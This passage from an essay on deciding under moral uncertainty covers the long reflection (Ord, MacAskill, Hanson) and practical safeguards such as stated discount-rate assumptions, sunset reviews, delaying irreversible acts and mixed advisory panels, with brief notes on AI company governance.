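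Congress may consider longer delays. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, take control of both houses in January 2027. The White House could still oppose such a bill.

### The long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed a much longer pause at a later stage. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord imagines humanity first making itself safe from catastrophes that would destroy its future. It would then begin a long reflection, in which people avoid irreversible choices and work out what kind of future is best. William MacAskill describes a similar period in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), though he thinks we are unlikely to achieve it fully and should aim for a society that keeps exploring moral ideas.

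Ord guesses that the reflection could be worth spending centuries on. If a big question had a 2% chance of being settled each decade, it would have a 45% chance of being settled within 300 years. A narrower question with a 10% chance per decade would have a 96% chance. Ord thinks people could act before philosophy is finished, as long as they are confident enough about the broad direction before each irreversible step. The case for waiting is that humanity's future could last for millions of years, so a few centuries of delay would be a small loss compared with choosing badly.

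The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing irreversible change would require something like a world government. Most large changes come from many small choices about technology, work and family, not from a single decision that a treaty could ban. To stop such changes for centuries, the government would have to control far more of people's lives than it would need to control to prevent a nuclear war. It could then decide who takes part in the reflection and when it ends, and a mistake by the people in charge might never be corrected.

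MacAskill recognises a version of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox. To keep the future open, people may have to lock in some institutions, such as free debate and limits on conquest. A narrower long reflection might ban only a few acts, such as claiming other star systems or making one group's power permanent. That would need much less control than Hanson fears, but everyone would still have to obey. If there were a 5% chance each decade that some state or company permanently broke the agreement, its chance of lasting 300 years would be 0.95^30, or 21%. At 1% per decade, it would be 74%.

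A long reflection may also fail to produce agreement. People who start with different intuitions could each reason carefully for centuries and become more consistent without moving closer together. The order in which they hear arguments, or who raises their children, might also determine where they end up. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the correct moral view and act on it, even in good conditions. They put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade, in which groups with different values each get much of what they care about.

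If that is right, a long reflection would help mainly by giving people time to rule out bad options and negotiate, neither of which requires complete agreement. It would still matter who took part, since slaveholders in ancient Athens could have reflected and negotiated among themselves for centuries without consulting the people they enslaved.

### Rules that keep mistakes correctable

Governments and companies can take some modest steps without waiting for a pause, such as stating the philosophical assumptions behind a decision. The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to judging public spending, breaks its standard discount rate of 3.5% into 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for the risk of catastrophe and 2% for the effect of rising incomes. Under separate guidance, officials should also test a rate without the 0.5% for projects with effects across generations, so a critic who rejects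 pure time preference can see whether it changes the result. This shows that officials can state such assumptions in a usable form, but it is harder to show that doing so improved their decisions.

AI companies can do something similar. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says that it doesn't try to settle what moral words ultimately refer to and hopes to avoid irrecoverable bets on the answer. Outsiders can therefore ask whether the company's training methods would be acceptable both if moral realism were true and if it were false.

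Review dates have a mixed record. Colorado passed a "sunset" law in 1976 under which some state agencies would close unless legislators renewed them, and about three dozen states soon had similar laws. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, often because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent staff, and its legislators have since abolished or merged dozens of agencies. This suggests that a review needs people paid to reopen the question. Otherwise, legislators can renew a rule every year without thinking about it, as Congress has done with its ban on funding embryo research.

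Limiting irreversible acts preserves the chance to use an answer that comes later. In 1996 the World Health Organization's member states planned to destroy the last known stocks of the smallpox virus by June 1999, but they have repeatedly postponed this while scientists study vaccines and treatments. They can still destroy the virus, but they couldn't easily have brought it back. Keeping an option open also has risks, and in this case the virus could escape from a laboratory in the meantime.

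Such limits also fail if even one person who is able to break them does so. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety issues and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. A court sent him to prison, but the children had already been born. In AI development, too, a single company might do irreversible harm. Amodei wants governments to be able to block both the release of a model and its use inside the company. Lifland agrees, but expects officials to face contested judgements because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risks.

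Finally, a public body can appoint advisers from rival schools. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had mostly liberal groups from Boulder, Colorado, and mostly conservative groups from Colorado Springs separately discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Afterward, the groups were generally more extreme and their members more alike. This is good evidence against choosing all the advisers from one side, though it doesn't show that a mixed panel would find the right answer.

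A divided panel can still show decision-makers where its members disagree. In 2002 the US President's Council on Bioethics unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but split over cloning embryos for research. Ten of the 17 voting members wanted a four-year moratorium, and seven would have allowed the research under regulation. Their report set out the moral case for each side, so Congress could see which claims separated them, although Congress passed neither proposal. Two years later the White House did not reappoint Elizabeth Blackburn or William May, who had both voted with the minority. A panel is more likely to keep its dissenters if members have fixed terms and the official who wants the advice can't choose all of their replacements.
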